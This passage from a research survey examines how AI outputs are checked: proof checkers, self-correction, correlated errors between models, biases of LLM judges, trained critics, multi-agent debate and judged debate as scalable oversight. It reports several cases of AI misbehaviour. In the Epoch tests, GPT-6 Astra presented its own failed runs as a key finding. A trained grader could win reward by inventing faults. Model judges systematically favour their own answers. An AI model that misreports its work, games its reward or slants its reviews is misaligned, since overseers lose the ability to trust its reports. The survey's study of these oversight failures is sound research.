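Tests cover only the cases that someone thought to include, so a program can pass them all and still be wrong. Proof checkers are stricter. Lean, the best known, is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can verify. Its checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic, and otherwise it reports where the proof fails. A model can submit hundreds of faulty proofs without harm because the checker will reject them all. The main remaining risk is that the statement in Lean doesn't mean what the mathematician intended, so a person still needs to read it carefully.

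With a perfect checker, repeated revision can therefore only raise accuracy, though some problems may be beyond the model however often it tries.

CorrectBench shows that outside evidence can greatly improve accuracy. The Reflexion method scored 68% on school maths without external tools and 90% with them. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, it scored 70% without tools and 88% with them. But CRITIC, another method that uses tools, lowered accuracy on school maths by nine points.

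The model also has to use feedback about its errors effectively. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that even with a reliable checker, a system must find the faulty part, choose among possible repairs and determine when to return to an earlier version.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, measured how well models correct their own answers when the feedback is always complete and accurate. Nineteen models wrote short texts to strict rules, such as an exact number of words or certain words in certain places. After each draft, a program listed every rule that the text still broke. If a draft had 112 words instead of 100, for instance, the model would learn that it had to cut 12. Each model could revise up to eight times.

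| Model | Texts that met every rule |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 92.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.8% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 69.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 56.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 17.4% |

The two strongest models, both from 2026, almost never failed. The tasks were simple and a program could check them completely, so these results don't show that the same models would repair a long proof or a large piece of software as reliably.

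Among the other models, size predicted performance poorly. Llama 3.1 8B did better than Qwen3 32B, which has four times as many parameters. Better first drafts did not fully explain the gaps between models. When Llama and three other small models revised the same drafts to an exact length, Llama's success rate was at least 42 percentage points higher than that of each of the others.

Some models hardly responded to the feedback. When another Qwen3 model was asked for changes ranging from cutting 10 words to adding 20, the typical change in length was zero. In 79% to 90% of failed attempts, depending on the type of rule, the model also produced a draft identical to an earlier one.

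Jiang and colleagues tried to break this repetition by deleting the earlier drafts and feedback from the conversation while keeping the current draft and the latest list of faults. In 83 cases where Llama had begun to repeat itself while trying to hit an exact length, the deletion made it 42 percentage points more likely to write something new on its next try. But only 22% of those cases ended with a text that met every rule, compared with 11% when the history stayed in place.

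## Does a second model catch what the first one missed?

Jiang and colleagues' program could list every rule a draft broke because the rules were exact. No program can check a medical answer or a research paper that way, so operators often have another language model check them.

A second model can review the first one's answers as a grader, a critic or a gatekeeper. A grader scores each answer, usually against a list of criteria. A company comparing two chatbots, for example, might have a grader score 10,000 replies that its staff don't have time to read. A critic lists an answer's faults for a person, who then decides what to do. A gatekeeper accepts or rejects answers, for example by publishing any reply that scores at least 4 out of 5 and sending back the rest. For a gatekeeper, the catch rate is the share of wrong answers it rejects, and the false-reversal rate is the share of right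 answers it rejects.

Operators hope a different model will make different mistakes. If the two models are wrong on the same cases, the review will catch few errors, as with the two moderators whose errors were correlated.

### Wrong in the same way

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models make the same mistake, using over 350 models and multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they counted how often both picked the same wrong option. They included only questions that both models got wrong, because two good models agree on most questions by both being right.

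| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong option, on average | Expected if wrong choices were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Suppose a model gets 200 of 1,000 four-option questions wrong, and its reviewer gets 100 of those 200 wrong too. The reviewer rejects any answer that differs from its own. At Helm's average rate, the two models choose the same wrong option on 60 of those 100 questions, so the reviewer passes 60 errors and rejects 140, a catch rate of 70%. If its wrong choices were random, it would pass only about 33. Replacing the rejected answers with the reviewer's own would correct just 100 errors, because the reviewer is also wrong on the other 40.

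Models agreed on wrong answers more often when they came from the same company, shared an underlying design or were similar in size. More accurate models also agreed on wrong answers more often, even after Kim and colleagues adjusted for those factors. This makes it harder for operators to choose a reviewer, since they would naturally want an accurate model.

Some of the models' agreement may come from the questions. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a well-informed model may be drawn to a wrong option that is nearly right. If the answer key is wrong, two models that give the right answer will also appear to share an error. Something similar happened when the physics graders first marked GPT-6 Astra wrong, though it was the specialists who were mistaken.

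*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. In its simplest form, the measure compares how often two models match (both right or both wrong) with how often they would match by chance. Two models that are each 90% accurate would match on 82% of questions if their errors were unrelated. If they actually match on 91%, which is halfway from 82% to 100%, their similarity is 0.5. The full version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model assigns to each option.

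Among 130 models, the more accurate ones made mistakes that were more alike, even when the models came from different developers. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't explain much of the trend. Both studies used models from early 2025 or before, so they can't show whether the trend has continued.

Shared errors also affect people who get a second look without asking for a review, such as job applicants who are turned down by one employer and try another. Kim and colleagues simulated employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% would get no interviews. When language models did the ranking, about 20% got none, even with 20 different models. Some of those applicants were presumably a poor fit, so not all the rejections were mistakes.

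### From a score to a catch rate

Goel and colleagues also had nine models grade other models' written answers to difficult questions without an answer key. One grader, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct. On multiple-choice versions of the same questions, the smaller model got 41% right.

If its written answers were equally accurate, 59 out of every 100 were wrong, and the grader rejected only 29. The grader therefore caught at most 49% of the wrong answers, and it caught that many only if it never rejected a right one. If it rejected one right answer in ten, it caught about 42% of the wrong ones. Approval was some evidence that an answer was right, but at least 42% of approved answers were wrong, compared with 59% of all answers.

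The true catch rate was probably lower still, because questions are usually harder without options to choose from.

The same grader passed a smaller share of written answers from Llama-3.1-70B, a better model from another company, than from the weaker Qwen model. Llama got 51% right when given answer options, and the grader passed 67% of its written answers. By the same arithmetic, the grader could have caught at most 67% of Llama's errors. Across all nine graders, models that made mistakes similar to the grader's received higher scores, even after Goel and colleagues adjusted for accuracy.

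### A preference for its own work

Self-preference is a model's tendency to overrate its own output. It is hard to measure because a model that ranks its own answer first may be right. *Beyond the Surface*, a 2025 paper, therefore compares a model's scores for its own answers with separate judgements of their quality.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) compared how models ranked their own answers with how other models ranked them. Eight models answered 620 questions from practising American doctors, and each then ranked all eight answers without being told which model had written them. If a model ranked its own answer third and the other seven ranked it fifth on average, its bias was two places.

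All eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. The bias ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above more than 99% of its rivals', but its bias was only 0.97 places because the other models usually put its answer near the top too.

Hiding the names evidently did not prevent self-preference. On a subset of questions, revealing the names reduced the bias slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. The models may be responding to a familiar style or to the kind of evidence they would have cited themselves. That would fit *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which found a stronger bias for outputs that the judge identified as its own.

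Ansari and colleagues reported these results before doctors had finished their own review of the answers. A model might sometimes detect a real merit in its answer that the other seven miss, but it would be surprising if this explained the results for all eight.

Other tests found less self-preference, or found that models underrated their own work. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), models judged AI-written reviews of astrophysics papers. Anthropic's judge was slightly harsher (by 2.7 percentage points) than the other judges on reviews by Claude Opus 4.7, and OpenAI's judge showed no clear bias towards reviews by GPT-5.5. In *UDA* (2025), models' bias towards their own answers ranged from −38% to +90% on one set of questions, so some underrated their own answers. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, who found that more advanced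 models were no less biased and could be more biased.

A manager who let a model biased toward its own work choose between its draft and a colleague's could end up with the worse draft, since the colleague's may well be better. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, none of six models met the standard the group expects of its employees.

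An earlier round of Epoch's tests, in October, shows some of the faults a reviewer would need to notice. Six models each attempted 11 tasks once, with about as much background as a new employee would get (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a cluttered chart by Claude Fable 5.1 where a human designer drew a clean one. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

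Epoch's verdict on the chart may be partly a matter of taste, since Epoch was judging by its own house style. The mistake about the failed runs is clearer, and a reviewer who read the results the way Astra did would have approved the report.

### When the reviewer sees an earlier verdict

A reviewing model often sees an earlier score, for example when a text comes back for a second round. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such a score influences the next one. Eight models graded 20 texts from 0 to 5, with a pass mark of 4. In some runs, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave a randomly chosen score below 4 as its earlier score.

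Seven of the eight models gave lower scores on average when they saw the earlier score. Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores fell by an average of 0.71 points, and its acceptance rate fell by 22 percentage points. GPT-4.1's scores fell by an average of 0.41 points, and its acceptance rate fell by 14 percentage points. Two of the Llama models hardly changed.

The models did not know that the earlier scores were random, so they had some reason to take them seriously. A text that another reviewer scored 2 out of 5 may well have a fault. But a grader weighing that evidence should react more strongly to a low score than to a near-pass. On one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1 moved from scores of 5 to scores beginning with 4 whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9.

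Kapetanovic and colleagues also tested 441 marketing messages that people had labeled as compliant, drifting from the rules, or prohibited. Llama 3 8B, a small model, had classified 219 correctly and 222 wrongly. GPT-4.1 then classified the messages again, at first without access to Llama's labels.

This blind review corrected 48 of the 222 errors (22%), but it mislabeled 52 of the 219 messages that Llama had got right (24%). Replacing Llama's labels with GPT-4.1's would therefore have lowered accuracy from 49.7% to 48.8%. On 66% of the messages that Llama had misclassified, GPT-4.1 chose the same wrong label without having seen Llama's. Perhaps both models misread the company's definitions in the same way.

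Seeing Llama's wrong label lowered GPT-4.1's catch rate from 22% to 11%, and GPT-4.1 kept that label 82% of the time.

For the messages that Llama had classified correctly, the researchers showed GPT-4.1 a false label. GPT-4.1 had classified 167 of these messages correctly on its own, and it switched 17 of them (10%) to the false label. The researchers did not test showing it the correct label. It would probably have kept more of the right answers, in which case showing the first verdict lowers both the catch rate and the false-reversal rate, much as deference does.

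Telling the model to ignore earlier scores cut the switches to a false label from 10% to 4%, but it did not reduce the effect of those scores on GPT-4.1's score for a summary. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning instead, the summary's score fell even further. Leaving out the earlier score avoids the problem.

Earlier decisions about other cases can affect a verdict too. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026), the recorded outcomes of past cases and the facts of those cases pushed a model's decisions in opposite directions. The paper also cites a study by Temkit of 12 models, in which positive or negative turns earlier in a conversation shifted later judgements, mostly on items the model was uncertain about. Operators are most likely to want a second opinion on those items.

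### Trained critics

Developers can train a model specifically to find faults. An early example was CriticGPT, which OpenAI presented in 2024 in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. Trainers inserted bugs into programs and described them, so the developers knew what a good critique should mention. On programs with naturally occurring errors, CriticGPT caught more bugs than the people OpenAI paid to review the code.

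The critic also reported bugs that didn't exist. A programmer who believes a false report may break working code, so catching more errors also means reversing some correct decisions. People working with the critic found about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones. They could check a suspected bug against the code, which is much easier than finding one.

DeepSeekMath-V2, a November 2025 system from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, writes mathematical proofs in ordinary prose and uses a trained grader to find their weaknesses. During training, the grader could earn its reward by giving a bad proof the right low score while listing faults that didn't exist, so DeepSeek added another check on whether the faults were real. Using a large amount of computing power to write, check and revise proofs, the system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a very hard competition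 for North American undergraduates.

Systems of this kind generate many candidates and keep those that pass review. Unlike the proof checker Lean, a grader that reads prose can accept a wrong proof, so its catch rate has to be very high. Suppose a model writes 20 proofs of a theorem and only one is right. A grader that passes every good proof and catches 95% of the bad ones will pass the good proof and, on average, about one bad one, so only about half of the proofs that pass are right. If the grader catches 99% of the bad ones, about 84% of the proofs that pass are right.

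Repeating the check may not remove the rest, because a grader, like other reviewers, can miss the same error every time.

### When checking is easier than answering

Most people need a while to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 works. Many proofs are also easier to check than to write. The writer has to find the idea, whereas the reader can test one step at a time and reject the proof if any step is invalid. A model may therefore be able to judge a proof that it could not have written.

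Researchers call this difference in difficulty the generator-verifier gap. Goel and colleagues suggest that similarity between models may still matter where the gap exists, since a grader could give higher scores to solutions in certain styles.

The gap may also explain why, in Kapetanovic and colleagues' results, the earlier score lowered grades for code reviews by only 0.05 points on average, compared with about 0.3 for summaries, creative writing and factual answers. A code review gives the grader something definite to check, so the grader may rely less on the earlier score. But the test included only five models, and the effect on code reviews varied a lot between them.

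Checking the answer to a factual question can be as hard as answering it. A model asked whether a treaty dates from 1648 or 1658 has to know the date or look it up. The graders in Goel and colleagues' experiment had no answer key and relied on their own knowledge, which tended to have the same gaps as that of similar models.

Omissions are even harder to spot. If a medical answer leaves out a dangerous drug interaction, every sentence in it may still be true. The reviewer has to identify the interaction without any cue in the text, which is the task the first model failed.

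### Reviewing research papers

Academic peer review involves checking what a paper contains and noticing what it leaves out. Reviewers can follow a calculation on the page, but they have to think of a missing experiment themselves.

King and Worthington (2026) found in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* that AI-written reviews beat those of well-paid experts on every measure they could construct, even though journal editors and authors had judged the experts' reviews to be unusually good. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) reports that an AI judge and former journal editors both preferred the AI reviews in the large majority of cases. The editors' preference is the stronger evidence, because AI models tend to favor their own writing.

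King and Worthington cite a contrary comparison of 119 articles in the medical journal *BMJ Open*, in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did.

Several AI reviews together may add less than you would expect from their number. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) describes a study by Yuxiang Wei and colleagues in which eight models from different families reviewed 1,404 papers submitted to machine-learning conferences. Their combined reviews missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had identified. The panel's ratings agreed with independent human ratings about as well as the ratings of two or three people would.

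Nine models then decided whether to accept each paper. All nine went against the conference's actual decision on 11.2% of the papers when they read the AI reviews, and on 5.8% when they read the human reviews. In one case, all nine read the AI reviews and recommended a paper that the conference had rejected, but most of them rejected it after reading the human reviews instead.

These figures measure agreement with people, who also make mistakes. The count of missed weaknesses leaves out problems that only the models noticed. The comparison between adjudicators also favours the human reviews, because the conferences would normally have based their decisions on those same reviews.

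Wei and colleagues' results are compatible with King and Worthington's, because an AI review can be better than any single human review and still overlook something a person would notice. An editor who already has seven AI reviews would probably learn more from a human reviewer than from an eighth model.

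## Does debating over several rounds bring out the right answer?

The eight models in Wei and colleagues' study reviewed each paper without seeing one another's reviews. In a debate, models read what the others have written and can change their answers.

Researchers use "debate" for two different procedures. In multi-agent debate, models of roughly equal ability pool their answers by exchanging them and then voting. Judged debate, in which two models argue opposite sides, is designed for a judge who knows less than the debaters. Because the procedures differ in this way, results for one are weak evidence about the other.

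### Debating and voting

Suppose five copies of a model each answer the same maths problem alone. In the next round, each copy receives the problem again, along with all five answers and their working, and writes a new answer. After two or three rounds, the system returns the most common final answer. In some versions, each copy sees only a few of the others' answers, or a central copy combines all the answers. Debate is meant to help a copy that has made a mistake recognise correct working in another copy's answer.

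The system could also have counted the votes before anyone debated. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared the two options using five copies of a small model on seven tests, covering subjects including maths, medicine, logic and common sense.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One copy alone | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote on the five first answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Vote after two rounds of debate | 73.8% | 69.3% |
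| Vote after three rounds | 71.1% | 67.9% |
| Vote after five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |

For both models, the immediate vote did best. Much of Qwen's gap comes from simple arithmetic, where the immediate vote was right 99% of the time and the vote after three rounds only 67%. Without that test, Qwen would average 73.2% with an immediate vote and 73.4% after two rounds of debate. Llama would still score about 2.5 points lower with debate than with an immediate vote. Two rounds of debate also take 15 answers, while an immediate vote takes five.

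Debate did better in a larger comparison. In *M3MAD-Bench*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) ran five models on seven text-only tests. For four of the models, two rounds of debate between three copies scored 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points higher than a vote on five answers. For the fifth, debate scored 0.2 points lower. A version in which one copy had to oppose the other scored 2 to 14 points below the vote. Much of that loss may come from the copy having to oppose right answers as well as wrong ones.

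### Why debate may leave accuracy where it was

Choi and colleagues proved a theorem that could explain these small effects. Under their assumptions, a round of debate doesn't change an agent's expected belief in the right answer. (An agent here is one of the debating copies.)

Suppose each of five agents has a bag of five balls, three marked with the right answer and two with a tempting wrong one. An agent answers by drawing a ball at random and then puts it back, so it is right 60% of the time. If three of the five agents answer correctly in the first round, each agent adds three right balls and two wrong ones to its bag, one for every answer it has seen, including its own. Each bag now holds six right balls and four wrong ones, so each agent's chance of being right is still 60%.

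If four agents had started out right, the chance would have risen to 70%, and if only two had, it would have fallen to 50%. The average over all possible first rounds, weighted by how likely each is, is exactly 60%. The same reasoning applies to every later round. Mathematicians call a quantity like this a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its current value. A single debate can move towards the truth or away from it, but over many questions a round spoils as many answers as it fixes, much as if the model had tried again.

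Voting does improve on a single agent's 60% accuracy. If the agents draw their answers independently, a majority of five is right 68% of the time, and a majority of 101 is right about 98% of the time. When three of the five agents start out right, an immediate vote is certain to return the right answer, but after a round of debate, each agent draws again with a 60% chance of being right, so the vote is right only 68% of the time.

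Debate can also correct a vote that would have been wrong. But over all possible first rounds, the vote after one round of debate is right about 67% of the time, compared with 68% for an immediate vote. Accuracy falls slightly because the agents have all added the same balls to their bags, so they now tend to be right or wrong together. For the same reason, the chance that all five agree rises from about 9% to 12%, although no agent has become more accurate.

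### What breaks the theorem

The theorem assumes that each agent's belief equals the average belief of the agents whose answers it sees. This holds when the agents are copies of one model and all see one another's answers. It can fail when each agent sees only some of the others, although Choi and colleagues found that average accuracy still changed little in short debates of that kind. The theorem also assumes that agents count every answer equally and ignore the reasoning given for it. Real models do read that reasoning, so the theorem describes what happens if reading it doesn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

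Choi and colleagues describe their agents' average accuracy as essentially flat across five rounds, and on most tests it was. But on formal logic, Qwen's accuracy fell steadily from 49% in the first round to 40% in the fifth. A neutral process should not produce a steady decline, so these agents must have been more easily swayed by wrong answers than by right ones.

An agent can do better than the theorem predicts if the others report how confident they are and are more confident when they are right. Suppose the three agents with the right answer report a confidence of 8 out of 10, and the two with the wrong answer report 6. If each answer is weighted by its confidence, the right answer gets 67% of the weight (24 of 36 points) instead of 60%. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* that under these conditions, belief in the right answer tends to rise from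 round to round.

Models are often confident when they are wrong, so Zhu and colleagues trained theirs to report confidence accurately and to use the confidence that other models reported. With this training and a more varied set of starting answers, debate beat an immediate vote on all eight tests for both models, by 0.2 to 7.1 points. The gain doesn't seem to come just from training the models, since models that started from equally varied answers but had learned only to pick the best one did worse in 15 of 16 comparisons.

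Useful criticism can also produce a gain. *Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds a step to the theorem in which each agent judges the working for itself. In the bag example, suppose the agent also adds five balls after each round based on its own judgement, and that these include, on average, one more right ball than its current belief would give. Its chance of being right then rises from 60% to 67%, 71% and 74% over three rounds. The gains shrink because each new ball matters less in a fuller bag.

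The vote also becomes less useful as the agents' answers grow more alike. By Liu and colleagues' formula, five agents whose answers have a correlation of 0.5 are worth about as much in a vote as 1.7 independent ones. A debate can therefore improve for a round or two, while criticism still helps a good deal, and then decline as the vote helps less.

Ordinary reasoning models may not be good enough critics to get even the early gain. Liu and colleagues tested five copies of Qwen3-8B-Base, which had already been trained on maths problems, on four sets of competition problems. Average accuracy was 54.2% when the copies voted immediately and 53.6% after one round of debate. When the training also included comparing conflicting solutions, accuracy rose to 56.7% with an immediate vote and 61.6% after debate.

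Varied starting answers help in a different way, because agents can't adopt a right answer that nobody has proposed. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) uses this point to reconcile the theorem with a 2025 proof by Hu and colleagues that debate can beat voting. That proof assumes that at least one agent starts with an answer that fits the truth better than it fits any alternative, and that the others can recognise the fit. If the agents are all alike and no answer stands out, the neutral theorem applies instead.

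To get more varied starting answers, Zhu and colleagues drew ten answers and kept the five that differed most. The share of questions on which at least one of Qwen's five answers was right rose from 79% to 91%. But picking for variety can eliminate a clear majority. If seven of the ten answers are 12 and the others are 13, 14 and 15, the varied set contains 12 only twice. On one broad test of knowledge, debates that used varied starts alone scored 2 points below the immediate vote for both models. In ordinary debates, the variety of the starting answers correlated only very weakly with the gain from debating (0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama).

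Different models can supply the variety more naturally. In *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment*, Ki, Rudinger and colleagues (2025) gave pairs of small models 2,600 short stories set in 75 countries and asked whether the behaviour in each story was acceptable in that country. Both models became more accurate after one exchange of feedback in 19 of 21 pairings. When Llama-3 was paired with Gemma-2, Llama-3 went from 63.7% to 66.5% and Gemma-2 from 68.9% to 76.7%. At least one of the two was right on 82.6% of the stories before they debated, so each could correct some of the other's errors.

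A larger model settled any remaining disagreements, which brought this pair to 79.7%. The larger model scored 79.2% alone, so an operator with access to it would have gained very little from the debate.

Mixing models doesn't always help either. In Li and colleagues' tests, mixed teams mostly performed between the best and worst single-model teams. Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so a mixed team may be less varied than it looks.

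### More rounds

Recent experiments mostly show that any benefit comes early. In Liu and colleagues' tests, accuracy rose in the first rounds and then declined on three of the four sets of problems. Li and colleagues found that accuracy levelled off or wavered, with a slight fall on competition maths. Adding agents was a better use of computing power than adding rounds. Going from two agents to six raised accuracy from 53.4% to 56.6% on the maths test and from 66.6% to 70.2% on a test that combined maths with images.

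*Completing Missing Annotation* (2026) followed 651 cases in which models had agreed after one round on whether a document was relevant to a search. The researchers made the models continue debating through round five. The share of false agreements was lowest in round two, at 3.9%, and had returned to 5.1% by round five. That is a difference of about eight cases, which could be chance. The problem was clearer in cases still unsettled after two rounds, where further debate pushed the models towards "irrelevant" even when the document was relevant.

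Debates in which the models speak one after another seem to improve for slightly longer. In a pilot on 50 graduate-level science questions, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (*When Order Matters*, 2026) found that accuracy and agreement both rose until about the fourth round and then levelled off.

When models speak in turn, the order can also matter, because only the first speaker answers without having read anyone else. Xu and colleagues grouped one stronger model with two copies of a weaker one and changed only the speaking order. On questions where the two sides had disagreed beforehand and one side's answer won, the stronger model's answer won 80% of the time when it spoke first and 59% when it spoke last. The group's accuracy was 68.8% with the stronger model first and 66.4% with it last.

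Even the worse order beat the stronger model alone, which scored 62.3%. Either the weaker models, which scored 41.3%, contributed something, or the stronger model benefited from having several attempts. The comparison doesn't separate these explanations, because a debate produced twelve answers and the stronger model alone gave one.

The stronger model's correct answer can get lost in a debate, as happened with an engineering question about what determines the size of a key, the small piece of metal that locks a gear to a shaft. Alone, the stronger model correctly chose the shaft's diameter. In the debate, two weaker models answered first, choosing the key's thickness. The stronger model then gave the same answer as them and never mentioned the shaft's diameter. All three models repeated the mistake through the last round.

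When Xu and colleagues instructed the stronger model to be less agreeable, it kept its answer to the same question and criticised the others' reasoning. Both weaker models switched answers in the second round. Across all the tests, this instruction raised accuracy by 1.6 points when the stronger model spoke last.

The first speaker's advantage may not carry over to debates in which everyone answers at once. Xu and colleagues cite an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues had agents answer independently, then varied only the order in which the agents read one another's answers. The answers read later had more influence.

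### How agreement hides a lost answer

When five agents split three to two, an operator can see that the answer is in doubt. If the two in the minority were right but the debate persuades them to switch, the operator sees five identical answers and has less reason to check than before.

In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), agreement among copies of Qwen2.5-7B reached 90.1% after three rounds of debate, but their joint answer was right only 60.7% of the time. At least one agent had the right answer on 74.3% of the questions, so the group had often outvoted a correct agent.

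The same researchers also had agents review their own answers in isolation and then vote. For another model, Ministral, they found 100 problems that the isolated agents solved and the debaters did not. At least one debater had been right in the first round on 96 of these problems. On 56, most of the debaters had been right, so an immediate vote would have returned the correct answer. These 100 problems exaggerate the harm done by debate, because they exclude the problems that only the debaters solved.

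The side that starts with more agents usually wins. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) examined groups of three that began with a two-to-one split and ended in agreement. In 73% to 83% of cases, depending on the model, they settled on the majority's original answer, which a vote would have returned without any debate.

Such a result could still reflect good arguments, if the majority tends to be right and explains itself well. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) tested how much the arguments matter. Models from seven companies judged whether 600 pieces of code were correct, first separately and then over three rounds of debate. The first round removed most of their disagreement. The researchers compared a full debate with simpler treatments, such as asking the models to reconsider or showing them only the others' verdicts. The simpler treatments produced most of the convergence, and the arguments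 added only about 4 percentage points.

An agent that gives in may still carry traces of its first answer. *Silent Dissent* (2026) had three copies of a model debate facts and used their internal activity to estimate which answer each copy favoured. In later rounds, the stated answers of one model, Qwen3.6-27B, were right as little as 30% of the time, while the answers inferred from its internal activity were right 66% to 69% of the time. Few operators can read a model's internal activity, and the method did not reliably improve the group's answer across models.

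Stopping a debate once all the debaters agree saves computing time but leaves any wrong answer they agree on uncorrected. In *From Debate to Decision* (2026), debates with this rule usually ended within the first two rounds. On engineering questions, 17.4% of the agreed answers were wrong. In other subjects, the share ranged from about 5% to 32%.

Agents can also all be wrong from the start. Li and colleagues read 100 failed debates and judged that in 65 of them the agents had reinforced one another's mistakes. In another 17, a right answer came up during the debate but wasn't selected in the final step.

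Debate can also reduce agreement. In *The Consistency Illusion* (2026), three agents lacked a majority answer on 0.4% of one set of questions before they debated and on 15.2% after one round. When each agent had to state a claim and name the grounds for it, the share of questions without a majority answer was 0.6% before the debate and 0.4% after one round. The drop in agreement may therefore come partly from how the agents stated their answers.

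### Why lies might be harder to defend

Judged debate began as a proposal for supervising AI systems that know more than the people in charge of them. In 2018 Irving and colleagues argued in *AI safety via debate* that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, a judge who couldn't find the truth alone could find it by watching two well-matched debaters attack each other's claims.

Suppose two debaters disagree about the total of a ledger with 1,024 entries, and the judge has time to check only one entry. The dishonest debater gives a total that is €500 too high. The honest debater asks for the totals of the two halves. These must add up to the false total, so at least one of them must be false too. The honest debater picks that half and asks again. After ten such questions, the dispute has come down to a single false entry, which the judge can easily check against the receipt.

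The argument requires a judge who can settle the final step and an honest debater who can tell which half is false. It also requires the judge to follow the evidence rather than the more persuasive speaker.

### Experiments with judges

In a 2024 experiment by Khan and colleagues, two models read a short story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge had not read the story but could see quotations that software had checked against it. Model judges were right 48% of the time without a debate and 76% with one. For human judges, the figures were 60% and 88%.

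Kenton and colleagues tried a wider range of tasks in the same year, including maths and programming. They also tested consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer that may be right or wrong, and found that judges did better with debate. Judges also did clearly better with debate than when answering alone if the debaters had a text that the judges couldn't see. The results of this second comparison were mixed on the other tasks.

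A judge who hasn't read the story can do little better than guess, so debate has plenty of room to improve the judge's accuracy. The debaters can also supply evidence the judge lacks, and each has a reason to quote passages the other leaves out. One quoted sentence may be enough to disprove a false claim about the plot. In a maths problem, the judge already has all the information but needs the skill to use it. The debaters can offer only more reasoning, and a judge who couldn't solve the problem may not be able to tell which reasoning is sound.

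This also limits what the experiments with stories can establish. A debate is unnecessary when the judge can be given the story, so the results matter mainly for material that is too long for the judge to read. They are weaker evidence about questions that are too hard for the judge to follow.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested debate with weaker models judging stronger models' answers, and the results favoured debate. Developers can use such judgments in training by rewarding the answers that the judge accepts. The paper also describes a 2025 study of four ways for weaker overseers to check stronger systems, including debate and a search for hidden flaws in code. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability between the overseer and the system, but every method worked less well as that gap widened.

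*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports results for people and for models.

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, on related subtopics | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |

The first rise is unlikely to be due to chance, but the second could easily be. Claude's fall narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The people first scored below the 50% that guessing would give if each question had two possible answers, as the format suggests, so they must have started with some mistaken beliefs. A debate that only made them doubt those beliefs and guess instead would have accounted for about half of their gain.

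The break-even rule helps explain why people improved more easily than Claude. People started with more wrong answers than right ones, so even a debate that changed right and wrong answers at the same rate would have raised their accuracy. Claude started with nearly six right answers for every wrong one, so a persuasive dishonest debater had many more answers to spoil than the honest debater had to fix. GPT-5.2 started with almost the same accuracy as Claude and improved, so the judge's ability to weigh arguments evidently matters too.

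### A flaw in an argument too long to check

In the ledger example, the honest debater had an easy task because they could always tell which half was false. Suppose instead that a dishonest debater argues that a bridge design is safe by making 1,000 claims about separate parts, one of which is false. The honest debater knows that the design is unsafe, because a scale model collapsed, but can't find the false claim in the time available. The judge checks a few claims and finds nothing wrong.

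The honest debater can only reply that there must be a mistake somewhere. A dishonest critic of a safe bridge could say the same, so the reply doesn't help the judge decide who is right. Researchers call this the problem of obfuscated arguments. It undermines the idea that lies are harder to defend, because the liar only has to produce a complicated argument, and the honest debater then has to search all of it for the mistake.

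In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose different rules. One debater, the prover, divides the argument into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, only has to estimate how likely each claim is to be true. The prover can then argue that one of these probabilities is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

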